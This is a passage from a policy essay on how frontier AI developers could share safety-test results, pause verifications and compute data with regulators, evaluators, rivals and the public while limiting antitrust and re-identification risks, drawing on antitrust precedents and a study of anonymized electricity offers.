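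The Frontier Model Forum warns that a regulator may be able to receive reports without being able to act on them. As in Ding's model, a confidential notice prevents accidents only if it reaches people who can use it, such as the makers of the vulnerable software.

The forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, since broad ones could make serious cases hard to spot among trivial ones and vague ones would lead companies to report different things. It considers voluntary sharing better suited to near misses and early warnings. It also argues that sharing information with other companies should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because such a duty would make companies share less.

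These concerns are reasonable, but together they could let the developer tell its competitors about the model without telling the regulator. In the example, nobody has attacked anything yet, so the test result might count as an early warning. A rule could prevent this by making the test result itself trigger the duty to report, whether or not the developer shares it. Companies would then have no reason to avoid the forum, because they would have to report either way.

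Third, an outside evaluator could see the data and publish only a verdict, as an auditor does with a company's accounts. In the example, the evaluator could inspect the training records and announce whether the developer had stopped the run, as its safety framework required. Rivals that had also paused would learn whether the developer was complying, but not its score or how much computing power it had used.

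The public would have to trust the evaluator, which can vouch only for what the developer lets it see. METR found this when Anthropic would not let it assess how the company divided its computing power. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators, which would help them investigate without a developer's permission. An evaluator would also have less reason to please the developer if it were appointed like the monitor who checks whether RealPage, the rent-setting software company, complies with its settlement. The government chooses that monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage can only suggest candidates.

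### Company figures or totals

Instead of limiting the audience, a regulator could publish only industry totals. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission once had a simple test for when such totals were safe. From 1993, they promised not to challenge health-care providers' surveys of prices or pay, except in extraordinary circumstances, if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to combine figures from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and nobody should be able to work out what any one provider charged or paid.

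Frontier developers would barely meet these conditions. Bommasani and colleagues named eight companies with frontier models in early 2025, but three are Chinese and might not report to an American regulator, which would leave five. No company could account for more than 25% of the five companies' total training compute, so the statistic would fail if their shares were 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If one company reported no training in a quarter, the other four would each need a share of exactly 25% for the statistic to pass.

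The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed later that year. Mekki (2023), in *Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks at GCR Live*, explained that the policy dated from a time when firms exchanged data in envelopes and by fax. Algorithms can now extract a competitor's strategy from old or combined data, and using an intermediary can make an exchange more harmful. Having five contributors also did not guarantee that an exchange was safe. The department had challenged one exchange that allegedly involved at least 15 poultry processors, and other exchanges among more than a dozen broadcasting groups.

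The criticism about algorithms applies especially to AI developers, whose business is finding patterns in data. Even a total that met all the old conditions could reveal one company's plans. Suppose five developers normally use a combined 100 units of computing power each quarter, and the total rises to 130. A developer whose own use hasn't changed knows that at least one of the other four has started something large. News of a rival's new data centre might show which one.

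Ravi measured how well such outside clues can identify the generating units behind anonymized electricity offers. The Texas grid operator names the unit behind each offer to sell power, while PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, replaces the names with codes. Ravi hid the Texas names as PJM does, then tried to recover them from public records of each plant's capacity, monthly output and operating days.

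One disguised gas-fired unit of about 760 MW had 70 candidate plants, and the correct plant ranked ninth on capacity alone. That plant's monthly output closely followed the amount the unit offered (correlation 0.92), and equipment there was idle on 126 of the 150 days when the unit offered nothing. With the clues combined, the correct plant ranked first.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units Ravi could check | 366 | 322 |
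| First guess correct | 25% | 15% |
| Right plant among the first five guesses | 45% | 39% |

About 70% of the fall in correct first guesses happened because public records for 2026 were still incomplete, so the disguise will weaken as agencies publish the rest. Ravi's success rate was roughly double for units above 150 MW, since generators of that size are rare and leave fewer candidates to choose from. Very large training runs are similarly distinctive.

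Exact totals had a different weakness, because someone who knew every other offer in a group could subtract them from the total to recover the last one. Outsiders who knew only when a unit had been offline were much less able to recover its offer, particularly if the unit burned fossil fuels.

Ravi's alternative is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals to limit how much anyone can learn about a single unit, whatever else they know. A lower value of the parameter ε means more noise and stronger protection. The table shows results for monthly totals. Its last column gives the correlation between the share of its power that each unit actually offered at high prices and the share estimated by someone who knew all the other offers in its group.

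| Release | Error in the market's supply curve | Correlation of estimate with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact totals | 7% | 1.00 |
| ε = 10 | 11% | 0.23 |
| ε = 4 | 25% | 0.08 |

The exact totals have an error because Ravi capped the contribution of the largest units.

Texas can tolerate this noise because about 1,270 units offer power there on an average day. The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contributor, and each of five equal developers would contribute a fifth of the total. Ravi's formula with ε at 10 implies that a monthly figure for their combined training compute would typically be off by about 42%, and a single yearly figure by about 12%. The yearly figure would be accurate enough to show that the industry had doubled its training compute, but neither figure could show whether one developer had kept to a pause. Ravi reaches a similar conclusion about electricity and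 leaves questions about single units to the market monitor, who already has the full data.

### How long to wait

Old information is less useful to rivals, and the RealPage settlement gives one example of how a rule can define "old". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. The company may train its models on that data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in force. RealPage's software generally may not show landlords one another's private data, however old or aggregated it is. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the settlement.

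The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases are longer. Data at least 16 months old is therefore treated as coming from expired leases, without anyone having to check. The department also notes that suitable limits depend on the industry, so there is no reason to copy the 12 months for AI. It is more useful to wait until the information no longer describes a current commercial decision.

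For a training run, that point might be the release of the model. In the example, a rival that learned of the result today would have four months before the release, perhaps just enough to finish a large training run of its own. If the developer published its progress measures only at release, the disclosure would give the rival no head start. But a developer could use a model internally and never release it, so the rule would also need a final date, such as six months after the test, which would serve the same purpose as the 16-month limit for leases.

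Delaying disclosure has a serious drawback if developers are trying to pause together. In the two-firm example from the theory of tacit coordination, the firms could sustain monopoly prices even if cheating took six months to detect, but they could sustain a pause only if detection took no more than three. Publishing the data after five months would therefore make the pause unsustainable while still allowing monopoly prices.

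Rule-makers therefore need to set more than one delay. The health-care policies offer a precedent, since a related safe harbour let buyers see current fees while competing providers saw only figures more than three months old. An AI rule could likewise impose a long delay on price and capacity data but let an evaluator report quickly on whether developers were keeping to a pause.

Quick verdicts on whether a developer has paused would also help developers enforce a slowdown meant only to raise profits. To limit this, the evaluator could confirm a pause only if a failed safety test had prompted it, and stop confirming it once the developer had fixed the problem. Developers could still choose a test that was easy to fail, so someone else should set the test.

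### One notice, several audiences

The table shows one way to divide up the notice in the example.

| Information | Regulator and evaluator | Makers of vulnerable software | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked and safeguards that failed | Within days | Within days, for their own products | Within days, for safety testing | After repairs |
| Whether developers are keeping to a pause | Full training records | Evaluator's verdict | Evaluator's verdict | Evaluator's verdict |
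| Score, training compute and loss | Within days | At release or after six months | At release or after six months | At release or after six months |

The first notice should be short. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a tight deadline produces unreliable reports if it is set as though the company has already found the cause. The developer could report the test result within days and send its full analysis later.

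Information would still leak between the columns. Other developers that received a new method of attack might guess that a rival's model had found it, and even guess which rival. The regulator could reduce this risk by sending them a test to run on their own models, without the result that prompted it. It could also tell software makers about a flaw without revealing whether a person or a model had discovered it. But a software maker that didn't know about the model might fix that one flaw without preparing for the hundreds that could follow.

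The public would know least during the most dangerous period. For up to four months, while the developer's staff might be using the model internally and thieves might try to steal it, people outside would know only what the evaluator announced. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly defenders can use the extra time. If they repaired the software in three weeks, there would be little reason to keep the hazard evidence secret for four months.

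### Who checks the secrecy

Every restriction in that table relies on developers and regulators keeping information secret for good reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that organisations also use trade secrecy to hide choices that benefit themselves but harm the public. The paper is about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, but frontier developers have the same temptation. A company could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and the people best placed to dispute that claim would never see the result.

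Regulators have similar reasons to prefer secrecy. An agency that received the notice and did nothing would face no criticism until something went wrong. It might also depend on developers for technical advice, or want to protect an industry that brings jobs and tax revenue. If only the agency and the company know about a danger, neither has much reason to reveal that the agency responded badly.

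Cofone and Strandburg want rules that give different audiences different information and stop organisations with something to hide from deciding what stays secret. They also suggest that if a system's mistakes mostly fall in one direction, or on one group of people, its owner should have to explain why or disclose more.

A regulator could adapt this idea to frontier developers by comparing each company's own risk ratings with an evaluator's. Suppose they disagreed about 10 models and the company gave the lower rating for nine of them. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, the company would give the lower rating for nine or more of the 10 by chance only about 1% of the time. The regulator could publish the count without revealing anything about how the models worked, then require the company to justify each item it wanted to keep secret.

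To let outsiders check its work, the regulator could publish how many notices it had received and how long it took to warn the people at risk. Rivals would learn little from these figures about anyone's prices or next model. A legislative committee or an independent inspector could read the notices themselves. Secrecy should also expire automatically, so that an official who wanted to extend it would have to give a reason. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, whose warnings are most important where outsiders have little information.
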